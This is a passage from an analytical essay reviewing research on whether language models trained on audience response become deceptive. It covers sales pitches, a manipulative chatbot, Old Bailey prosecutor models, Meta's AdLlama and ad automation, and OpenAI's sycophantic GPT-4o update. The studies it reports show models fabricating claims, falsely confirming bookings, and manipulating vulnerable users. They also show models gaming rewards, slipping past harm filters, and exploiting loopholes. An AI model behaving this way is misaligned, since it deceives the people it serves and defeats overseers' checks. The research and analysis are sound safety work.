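No published study seems to have let an agent redesign a page to raise conversions among real visitors and then counted the dark patterns it produced. The experiments on consumers used designs written by people, and the audits of models never showed the models' designs to customers. The claim that an agent optimizing for conversions would use dark patterns is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one.

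The strongest reason to doubt this is that models mostly draft the weaker kind of dark pattern. Their designs rely mainly on colors and prominent buttons, while hiding options worked better in the cookie experiment. But the stronger kind isn't rare. The 31 designs with no way back all came from four types of component, for which the models produced 288 designs. At that rate, 20 independent drafts of these components would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one such design. An agent that tested all 20 on customers could find out that such a design paid.

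The nearest existing work, *AgentA/B* (2025), describes a system in which AI agents with assigned personalities shop on a real website in place of customers, so that a company can try out a design before showing it to people. In a test on Amazon, the agents compared the usual panel of search filters with a shorter one, and the results agreed with those from human shoppers. The paper presents the method as a supplement to tests on people.

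If a company tests designs on simulated shoppers, its agent might be more likely to choose dark patterns. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns steered AI web agents to the wrong outcome in more than 70 percent of tasks, compared with an average of 31 percent for humans. If simulated shoppers are also that much easier to trick, a dark pattern will look more profitable in the simulation than it would be with real customers.

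A proper experiment would start from an honest page and let an agent rewrite it every week, keeping whichever version got the most sign-ups. A second agent would do the same but keep a version at random. Annotators who didn't know which agent or week a page came from would count the dark patterns. If the count rose equally for both agents, the cause would be the model's habits or the repeated requests for more sign-ups. If it rose faster for the first agent, customers' responses would be selecting for dark patterns, and a check of the model before launch would have missed that effect.

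## Do language models trained on audience response become deceptive?

Researchers have come closer to running this experiment with text than with web pages. In several studies, they trained language models on an audience's reactions and counted falsehoods before and after training. The counts usually rose, by between about one more false sales pitch per thousand and about five more invented claims per mock trial. But nearly all the audiences were also language models, and most of the trained models were small.

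### Pitches, speeches and posts

The invented silicone watch case came from the best-known of these studies, by El and Zou. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with two versions of each. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, and chose which version would win each member's purchase, vote or like. The two biographies printed in the paper are of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

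El and Zou trained each model in two ways. Under rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model learned to imitate whichever version most of the audience had chosen. Under text feedback (TFB), it also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of both versions. They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles, and had GPT-4o check the results for five kinds of harm. All figures in the table are percentages. The win rates come from contests between each trained model and the same model before this training, so 50 means no improvement.

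| | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections:** win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
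| **Social media:** win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

In their abstract, El and Zou describe a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure means that Llama's win rate was 6.3 percentage points above 50 percent. Total sales could not increase, because every simulated shopper had to buy one of two products. The two figures also come from different training runs. RFT produced a 6.3-point gain and a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation, while TFB produced a 5.9-point gain and a 14.0 percent rise.

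The election figures in the abstract combine results from two models. The 4.9-point gain came from Llama trained with TFB, but the rises of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populism came from Qwen trained with RFT, which gained only 2.4 points. Disinformation rose by 26.2 percent in the Llama run, so correcting the pairing doesn't always make the results milder. The social media figures all come from one run. El and Zou kept the same pairings in the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

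Some of these percentages depend on very few texts. The 14.0 percent rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 23 flagged pitches to about 27, out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 pitches from the untrained Llama, and 28, 26 and 26 from the trained one, so there was no difference in two of the three runs.

Qwen's social media posts are much stronger evidence. The number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to about 49, and the three checks barely disagreed. But Llama's flagged posts fell from about 80 to about 57. Both models' rates were around 5 percent after training, so perhaps each moved toward the amount of invented detail this particular audience liked.

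"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what GPT-4o checked for, which was any number not explicitly in the source. In one example, a trained model wrote that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. The check would also flag harmless rounding, and would miss any falsehood without a number. The populism check flagged phrases such as "take back", which may be unpleasant but needn't deceive anyone. Misrepresentation is the closest of the five to deception as defined here. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 misrepresentation examples, but that is too few examples to rule out a false alarm rate of 1 percent, which would produce about ten flags in 1,024 pitches.

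El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. In most comparisons, the average gain in win rate was at least as large as in the original experiment. Misrepresentation rose by 18 percent on average and populism by 19 percent, but disinformation in speeches didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. With this audience, the models sometimes became more competitive without becoming less honest, although the paper's title, *Moloch's Bargain*, suggests a trade-off between the two.

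### How much of the gain came from deception?

Misrepresentation can explain only a small part of Llama's success in sales. After TFB, GPT-4o flagged 2.6 percent of its pitches for misrepresentation. Even if those pitches had been certain to win, instead of having an even chance, they would have added only 1.3 percentage points to a win rate that rose by 5.9. A seller who deleted every flagged pitch would therefore lose few customers, though misrepresentation could explain more of the gain if GPT-4o missed a lot of subtler exaggeration, such as "high-quality materials".

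El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after TFB, and asked which made them more likely to buy. The trained model's pitch won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, very close to its 55.9 percent in simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated shoppers had realistic tastes. But at a rate of 2.6 percent, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would contain misrepresentation, so the test can show almost nothing about whether people prefer deceptive pitches. The result is also less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 implies, because El and Zou treated the 925 choices as independent, though they came from 38 people judging the same products.

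All three prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source, but the rate of falsehoods still increased. An instruction to be truthful is therefore not enough to prevent an increase under this kind of training. El and Zou didn't report a run without the instruction, so the instruction may still have prevented many more falsehoods.

They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, which rejected the election job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media jobs. The service would probably also accept a job from a shop that wanted to train a model on its customers' choices.

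### When users reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that could do much more damage than a slightly exaggerated sales pitch. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users who rated its replies. After each round, they trained the chatbot toward its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones.

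They built four settings in which they expected trouble:

- **Therapy:** users want to do something harmful, and approve of replies that encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking tool fails, and users, who can't see the error message, dislike hearing about it.
- **Advice:** users are undecided about doing something risky, and have a good experience if they go ahead.
- **Politics:** users like replies that agree with their opinions.

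The chatbot learned harmful behavior in all four within a few rounds. It told a chef with a history of heroin addiction that a small hit was "a great idea" before a food critic's visit. It confirmed restaurant bookings it hadn't made. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, without mentioning the danger. The booking reply is clearly deceptive, while the medical advice is closer to manipulation because it works mainly by appealing to the patient's wish for a break.

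In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by making only 2 percent of users reward them. The chatbot could also read notes describing each user's character, such as gullible or independent. It learned to behave harmfully with the vulnerable 2 percent and well with nearly everyone else. When two users sent an identical message about losing their temper at work and at home, the chatbot praised the independent one for facing the problem. It told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

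An owner who read 20 randomly chosen conversations would probably see nothing wrong. The bicycle shop's agent can't target people this way as long as everyone gets the same email, but it could if it wrote each subscriber a separate email using their past purchases and clicks. In further tests where half the users were vulnerable, the chatbot could also learn from subtle differences in users' first messages, though it sometimes had more trouble telling vulnerable users from the others.

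#### What the remedies did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

Those tests were poor at detecting harmful chatbots. Many of the chatbots scored about the same as the original model, and the one that targeted 2 percent of users was indistinguishable from it. The tests didn't include the cues that triggered its bad behavior. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations like those used in training, but generally only the company doing the training can do this.

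Their second remedy was a filter in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and vetoed those it judged harmful, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn from them. The researchers tried giving the filter a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

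In the booking setting, a filter stopped the chatbot from claiming false bookings. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all. It told someone interested in a film festival that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring, and suggested watching a trailer first. That advice is defensible, and a customer would be much less likely to notice the manipulation than a missing reservation. The experiment is an example of how training that selects for audience response can favor tactics a filter misses.

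The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and advice settings, GPT-4o-mini often didn't detect the problem. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

The main weakness of the study is that its designers decided what users would reward. They had no real users, partly because giving people harmful advice would have been unethical. The study shows that training can amplify bad incentives very efficiently, but it can't show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to advice that hurt them. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such people is enough, and their 2 percent result supports this.

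### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

A newer experiment doesn't depend on users who want bad advice. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in 1,221 cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger Qwen model played the juror. The prosecutor received a list of evidence that the juror couldn't see and made three speeches of about 500 words. After each speech, the juror gave its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

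With a fixed list, fabrication is much easier to measure than in an open debate, because a judge model can compare each claim with the evidence. The prompt also told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model raised a stubborn juror's probability of convicting from 10 percent to 59 percent on average. After 100 training steps, it raised the probability to 96 percent, but its invented claims also rose from about one per case to more than six. By the end, nearly every case presented to the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73 percent of cases presented to a juror who began undecided. An audience that is hard to persuade may therefore be riskier to train on, which matters for a shop whose product is hard to sell.

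This increase is far larger than the one in El and Zou's sales pitches, but the measures differ, since one study counts flagged pitches and the other counts individual claims. The training also differed. El and Zou's models learned from a single set of choices between two drafts, while the prosecutors kept producing new speeches and learning from the results. The formula for training on clicks predicts that stronger optimization will shift the output further toward whatever the audience rewards.

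Honest methods were also available to the prosecutors. Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 sets of speeches to see which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, after controlling for the case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe were among the most successful, but logical argument also did well. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest strategies, so training could increase whichever were easiest to find.

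In the study's list of strategies, appeals to fear and guilt, time pressure and claims of scarcity count as acceptable, but "I urge you to update your belief" surprisingly counts as coercive. The bicycle shop's headline about dead cyclists would be acceptable. The study is therefore better evidence about fabrication than about manipulation.

Wei and colleagues also tested remedies. Giving the model a list of acceptable and unacceptable strategies helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. Penalizing each unacceptable strategy had a more lasting effect. It cut their number by more than half, though it worked less well on distortion than on coercion. It also made the prosecutors much less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. The best results came from combining the penalty with the list and with clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. But the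 same judge model set the penalties and scored the results, so part of the apparent improvement could be distortion that this judge doesn't detect.

### Do the models know that their claims are false?

Wei and colleagues tried to separate deliberate deception from honest error. They collected claims that the prosecutors had invented and asked the models whether each one was true, sometimes as a standalone question and sometimes by interrupting the trial. The models accepted more of the false claims when playing the prosecutor. They also got worse at recognizing the same inventions as training went on, even though inventions from later in training were easier to spot. Some of the fabrication was therefore probably honest error.

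Error is probably not the main reason the models used unacceptable strategies. Wei and colleagues taught the models to recognize fabrication, and they became almost perfect at identifying invented claims, but they still used about as many unacceptable strategies as before. Some models that had the list of unacceptable strategies wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was off limits, then used it in the speech.

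Williams and colleagues gave their chatbots a private space to reason in. A few passages were consistent with strategic manipulation, but most of the reasoning was distorted toward justifying whatever behavior the training had rewarded. An owner who checks an agent's reasoning for bad intent could easily find instead a sincere-sounding explanation of why the customer is better off.

### Habits that spread

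Persuasion may be one case of a broader tendency to exploit flawed rewards. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, a workshop paper, describes five games with built-in loopholes involving proxy metrics, tool use and self-evaluation. Models trained on the games consistently learned to use the loopholes, at the expense of doing the task correctly or safely. They also used the same strategies on new tasks. Other models learned the strategies by training on the first models' output, so a company that trained a new agent on its old agent's best ads might also pass on the old agent's strategies for exploiting rewards.

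*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models to maximize a reward in simulations of real regulations, which left out the amendments that had closed known loopholes. The models rediscovered the loopholes without being told to look for them. Their refusal training rarely stopped them, because the task looked like ordinary optimization. When the researchers patched the rules, the models moved on to loopholes that were harder to detect.

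Neither study involves an audience, and a loophole that researchers have planted is easier to find than one that may not exist. The studies are more useful as evidence that harmful strategies can spread beyond the task on which a model learned them. The Old Bailey prosecutors also invented more claims when Wei and colleagues had them do tasks they hadn't trained on, selling houses or giving nutrition advice. The 8-billion-parameter model's invented claims more than doubled. A business that trained a model to write ads and then used it to answer customers' questions could therefore find invented claims in both the ads and the answers.

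### The audience or the training?

Falsehoods could increase after training for reasons unrelated to what the audience likes. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by 57 percent under RFT, the largest relative rise in the sales task, but the win rate stayed close to 50 percent. If the audience had been rewarding misrepresentation, one would expect the win rate to have risen at least somewhat.

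Further training by itself can make a model less truthful. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that models trained on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did worse on a test of truthfulness. Models trained on a similar amount of Reddit text declined about as much, so the likely cause was social media text in general. That explanation is less likely for El and Zou's models, which learned from their own writing. But El and Zou don't report results for a model trained on randomly chosen pitches, which would have been a useful comparison.

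The Old Bailey results are harder to explain this way. The cases and the method were the same, but training on persuasion alone increased the unacceptable strategies, while training with a penalty reduced them. This suggests that the reward caused the difference.

The effect also requires an audience that rewards falsehood, and some audiences don't. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, collected 2.8 million comments on Brazilian climate videos and trained versions of Llama-3-8B to write new ones. They predicted how many likes each generated comment would get by averaging the likes of the most similar real comments. The prediction was 7.25 likes for a model trained on the most-liked emotional comments and 2.20 for one trained on randomly chosen comments.

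Comments that accepted climate change were predicted to get 3.23 likes, compared with 1.91 for denial and 2.37 for extreme denial. The order stayed the same whether Dong and colleagues based the predictions on one similar comment or the average of five. An agent that optimized for likes from these viewers would therefore tend to drop denial, but if its operator had asked for denial, it would tend to favor the extreme version.

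These predictions are weak because nobody posted the generated comments, and a comment can resemble a popular one without being as likable. The choice of metric might also matter. With five similar comments, denial had slightly more predicted replies than acceptance, perhaps because people reply to argue. Still, the study is a useful counterexample to the idea that falsehoods always get more attention. Whether they do may depend on how many viewers already know the truth, and few buyers know, for example, what a watch case is made of.

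### Real people and larger models

The simulated audiences could reward deception more or less than real people would. A language model playing a shopper can't touch the watch case or ask for a refund, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrication because they have outside knowledge. But real people also have weaknesses that a simulation might lack.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) has the largest human sample, with 76,977 people in the UK. The most persuasive models and prompts tended to give the least accurate information. Post-training techniques, which are applied after a model learns to predict text, also made models less accurate when they made them more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 percentage points, more than the estimated 1.6-point gain from making a model ten times larger. How developers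 train a model may therefore affect its persuasiveness more than its size does.

The same experiments suggest an explanation that requires no intent to deceive. Whatever made the models put more information into their messages also made the messages more persuasive. A model under pressure to be specific will eventually run out of facts and may start inventing them. This would fit the silicone in the sales pitch and the extra evidence in the courtroom, both invented details that the source lacked.

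Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth gives a model an advantage with real people. They allowed several frontier models to lie and had them argue either for or against conspiracy theories. The models could substantially move average belief in both directions. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against. Training on those ratings would have rewarded the misleading conversations, which makes the users in the Williams study seem more plausible. However, large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

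The models in that experiment had permission to lie, and their conversations were about conspiracies, unlike a bicycle shop's conversations with its customers. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied thirteen frontier models running competing vending machine companies in a one-year simulation. Their instructions were to be profitable and didn't mention deception. Of the 2,583 emails that the agents sent one another, 12.6 percent contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. False claims were the most common, and the researchers could check many of them against the simulation's records.

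A model's business performance didn't predict how often it misbehaved, so the study gives little reason to think a business could avoid the problem by paying for a more capable model. But nobody trained these agents on the response to their emails, and the recipients were competitors, whom people also mislead more readily than customers. The study therefore measures how agents behave before training on audience response, which could increase the misbehavior. The odds of a bad email were 1.58 times as high when an agent was low on stock, and 1.65 times as high when it was replying to a bad email.

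## Has this happened in deployed systems?

In at least two publicly known cases, companies have trained language models on the reactions of real people. Meta trained one on clicks on Facebook ads and published the resulting gain in clicks. OpenAI trained one on users' ratings of ChatGPT's replies and had to withdraw it within days. Advertising platforms have automated most of the other steps in a persuasion loop. There is much less public evidence on whether a marketing agent has published false claims because those claims performed well.

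### AdLlama on Facebook

AdLlama, which Jiang and colleagues built for Meta, is the clearest field case of a model learning from clicks. It worked inside a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types an ad, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five texts to run. Meta's delivery system then favors the best performers.

The first version of the tool, which Meta released in November 2023, used a model that imitated existing ads rewritten to instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". The researchers trained AdLlama's reward model on pairs of past ads from an older feature, in which advertisers entered several texts of their own for the same ad. They discarded some texts, including those with fewer than 2,000 views, which left about 7 million pairs.

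The difference between the reward model's scores for two texts, r₁ and r₂, sets the predicted probability that the first text has the higher CTR:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores give each text a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual results as probable as possible. On pairs it hadn't seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, only a little better than chance. Noise in the clicks probably explains some of the errors. With 2,000 views each, a text with a true CTR of 3.2 percent would beat one with 3.0 percent less than two times in three, so even a perfect model would often appear to be wrong.

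When the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, the model tended to write texts that were too long, so they added the length penalty. They also found that after a certain number of steps, the score could keep rising while the texts became irrelevant or repetitive, as Goodhart's law would predict.

They dealt with this by choosing which saved version of the model to use, based on a second reward model trained on different data and a small round of human ratings. These checks are good at catching text that reads badly, but a fluent exaggeration might well get past the human raters. If exaggeration gets clicks, the second reward model would score it highly too, because it was also trained on clicks.

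From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to 17,217 randomly chosen US advertisers and an imitation model to 17,632 others. The click-through rate was about 3.3 percent with AdLlama and about 3.1 percent with the imitation model, a relative gain of 6.7 percent. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a hundred (p = 0.0296). AdLlama probably did get more clicks, but the standard error implies that the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 13 percent.

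Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more ad variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, but didn't create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But more variations also give the delivery system more texts to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the wider choice rather than better writing.

The study measured clicks, views, ads and ad variations. Jiang and colleagues describe the gain as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they didn't report purchases. They also didn't measure accuracy, complaints or deception in the published results. Based on the paper's averages, the AdLlama group created about 343,000 ad variations. If training on clicks had made one more variation in every thousand misleading, there would have been about 340 more misleading variations, and the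 published results could have looked the same. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether AdLlama deceived anyone.

The advertisers' approval guarded against some errors. A watch seller knows what the case is made of and would probably delete the word "silicone" if it was wrong, but has less reason to delete text that makes the watch sound slightly better than it is.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that future versions could give more weight to texts that advertisers are likely to select. This would help if advertisers reject false claims. But it would also train the model to write whatever advertisers will select, including false claims they miss, and their selection is the only human check on the model.

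AdLlama learned from past ads in a single round of training, so it was not a complete persuasion loop. Jiang and colleagues propose completing the loop by feeding the results of machine-written ads back into training, which they say could help the model discover new trends. They also suggest using the method for personalized emails, product descriptions and customer support.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

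On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update unintentionally made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favor agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy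 in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between acting on the testers' unease and acting on the users' approval, and it released the update.

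The A/B test was a poor check because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also part of the new reward. A model trained to get more approval will usually do well on a test that counts approval. The shop's agent has the same problem if its owner judges the emails by their click-through rate.

OpenAI discovered the problem after the release by monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a few days was long enough for the model to give a great deal of bad advice.

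This episode makes the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which chatbots learned harmful behavior from simulated ratings, look less artificial. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs data in particular, since OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a test of each. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whom *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes, was more critical of the thumbs data than the company was, and considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

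### Would clicks have the same effect?

In some ways, an agent that counts clicks is in a worse position than OpenAI was. OpenAI's main reward signal had limited the model's eagerness to please, and the trouble started when that signal lost influence. The bicycle shop's agent has only clicks, with no other signal to offset them.

A click is also a cruder judgment than a thumbs-up, because readers click on a headline before they see the page and can't take the click back if the page disappoints them. ChatGPT's users rate a reply after reading it, and they can press thumbs-down. If even those ratings can push a model toward telling people what they want to hear, clicks seem unlikely to be safer.

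But the chatbot was more dangerous than an email campaign. Flattery works best when the flatterer knows a person's hopes and worries, and many people tell ChatGPT theirs. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't focused enough on how often people used the model for deeply personal advice. The shop sends everyone the same email, and most readers expect an advertisement to be one-sided. An update to a model's weights can also affect all of its conversations, whereas a bandit that picks a misleading headline affects only that headline.

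The shop would probably take longer than OpenAI to notice a problem. OpenAI had an enormous number of users, staff watching for trouble, and a sudden change it could compare with the week before. The shop's emails might change only slightly each week, so the owner would have no single update to blame or undo.

### How much of an ad campaign runs itself?

By late 2026, a business could leave nearly all the work on a Facebook or Instagram campaign to Meta's software. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main set of automated tools. The advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and material such as pictures and text. The system decides who sees which version, where they see it and at what price. If the advertiser describes the customers it wants, the system treats the description as a suggestion, and only location and minimum age are practical limits.

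Advertising systems have tested content automatically for years. Meta's automated shopping campaigns, announced in August 2022, could try up to 150 combinations of creative material. Meta said the campaigns cut the cost per purchase by 12 percent in a study of 15 A/B tests.

Writing has become more automated since then. In June 2026, Meta announced new tools for creative work, testing and text generation, according to Hutchinson's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (2026). Hale's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) says advertisers would only need to provide context and guidance. In October, the company added AI agents that create and optimize campaigns, and more connections to outside AI tools, according to Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*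 (2026) describes a studio in which marketers can generate several versions of the same video with different captions, lengths or endings.

A fully automated Advantage+ campaign optimizes for sales, app installations or leads (people who might become customers) rather than clicks. This is an improvement, because the "new rules for bike lights" headline would get no credit for readers who left without buying anything. But if a reader bought a light because they believed the rules had changed, the system would still count the purchase as a success.

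Advertisers still set the objective and the budget, and can switch features off. MediaPost's *Meta To Advertisers* reports that they can also specify a tone and list words that the generated text must not use. Such a list could keep the word "guaranteed" out of an ad, but the model can generate the same promise in other words.

More importantly, some of Meta's AI features now change ads without the advertiser's approval. The online bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made. Rijo (2026) explains in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* that an account update had opted the business into a generative AI feature. Bookshop.org said that Meta had "'enhanced' (or ruined, really)" the ad without its knowledge, and turned off all of Meta's AI ad features. Exverus, an advertising agency, said that Meta's tools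 had added links, translated text and generated images, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled those features. The agency pulled live ads to remove the changes.

AdLlama's text reached the public only if an advertiser chose it, whereas changes made by these features go out unless an advertiser finds the setting and turns it off. The advertiser's chance to object therefore doesn't show that a person approved the ad.

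Meta also planned to change its contract with advertisers. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new terms would have covered even features that Meta itself had switched on, whereas the earlier wording assumed that the advertiser had chosen to use them. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that the company delayed the terms indefinitely in November.

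Performance data can also influence how much control advertisers keep. In January 2025, Meta removed an option that let advertisers exclude people by their detailed characteristics, saying that campaigns did 22 percent better without it. An advertiser might have had a good reason for an exclusion that reduced sales, such as not wanting to advertise loans to people likely to be in debt. A test that measures only results would show such an exclusion only as worse performance.

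### Errors and winners

The incidents that advertisers reported in autumn 2026 come close to the feared case, in which an unsupervised marketing agent publishes false claims because they perform well, but don't quite match it. (Scam ads, which Meta's systems have failed to block in very large numbers according to OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), are a different problem, since the scammers intend the deception.)

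In the closest incident, Bram Van der Hallen, a digital marketing adviser, found that Meta's tools could take offers from a shop's website and show them in the shop's ads, even if the shop had copied the ad from one with promotions turned off. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) says that the shop could prevent this by changing a separate setting in Meta's Commerce Manager. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) points out that Meta's current ad terms let it crawl advertisers' websites, which gives it easy access to such offers.

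The discounts were real, so the ads weren't necessarily false. An ad could mislead customers if it showed an offer that had expired or that applied only to some of them, but Hutchinson reports no such case. There is also no sign that the tools showed the discounts because customers had clicked on them. The fault was that the software ignored what the shop had asked for. Similarly, Bookshop.org complained about an unwanted picture, not a false claim.

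Some AI agents make things up without any encouragement from an audience. Three Meta engineers wrote that one of the company's agents had worked in demonstrations but "started hallucinating", or inventing information, once it was in real use. Meta's solution was to give the agent less freedom. As Rijo describes, the company divided the agent's work among 14 more limited agents and left only one of seven steps to a language model's reasoning. Changing the agent's reward would not have helped, because the reward hadn't caused the problem.

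Suppose the bicycle shop's agent says that a light runs for 40 hours on one charge, when the true figure is 14. If the agent misread the product page and put the wrong figure in all twelve drafts, clicks had nothing to do with the error. If only one draft had the wrong figure and the agent sent it to 2,800 people because it got the most clicks, then selecting for clicks spread the false claim. The model may have made the same unintentional mistake in both cases, and better product data would fix both. But in the second case the agent would still favor any remaining mistakes that made a product sound better.

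One way to tell the difference is to look at many errors together. Careless mistakes should sometimes make a product sound worse, for example by giving the light a battery life of 4 hours. Selection by clicks will tend to discard those mistakes and keep the ones that make the product sound better. Models may exaggerate even before any selection, since they have read a lot of advertising, so the fair comparison is between the drafts an agent kept and the ones it rejected. If the errors in the kept drafts favor the seller more, the clicks are probably responsible.

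Outsiders can rarely compare the ad that ran with the drafts that were rejected, because they don't see those drafts, how many clicks each one got, or when the system shifted its traffic. The advertiser or the platform may have those records, but neither has much reason to publish them. A customer would therefore see a false claim that won a click test as an ordinary mistake, and if the customer complained, the advertiser could honestly call it one.

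## What have regulators punished, and who answers for an agent's words?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US federal consumer protection agency, can usually act against a false advertisement under Section 5 of the FTC Act without showing that the company meant to mislead anyone. This suits agents that optimize their own persuasive content better than a law about intentions would, because nobody has to decide whether a bandit algorithm can have intentions. But what a company knew can still affect how much it pays, and in some of its best-known cases the FTC drew on the company's own tests and internal messages.

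### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 covers two kinds of conduct, each with its own test. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled, and it presumes that express claims are material. If the watch case in El and Zou's experiment wasn't silicone, a real seller who used that pitch would have little defense against a deception charge.

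Under the same statement, a seller who attracts a customer with a deceptive claim may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. "New rules for bike lights: is yours legal?" could therefore be illegal, even though the page it leads to eventually explains that the rules haven't changed.

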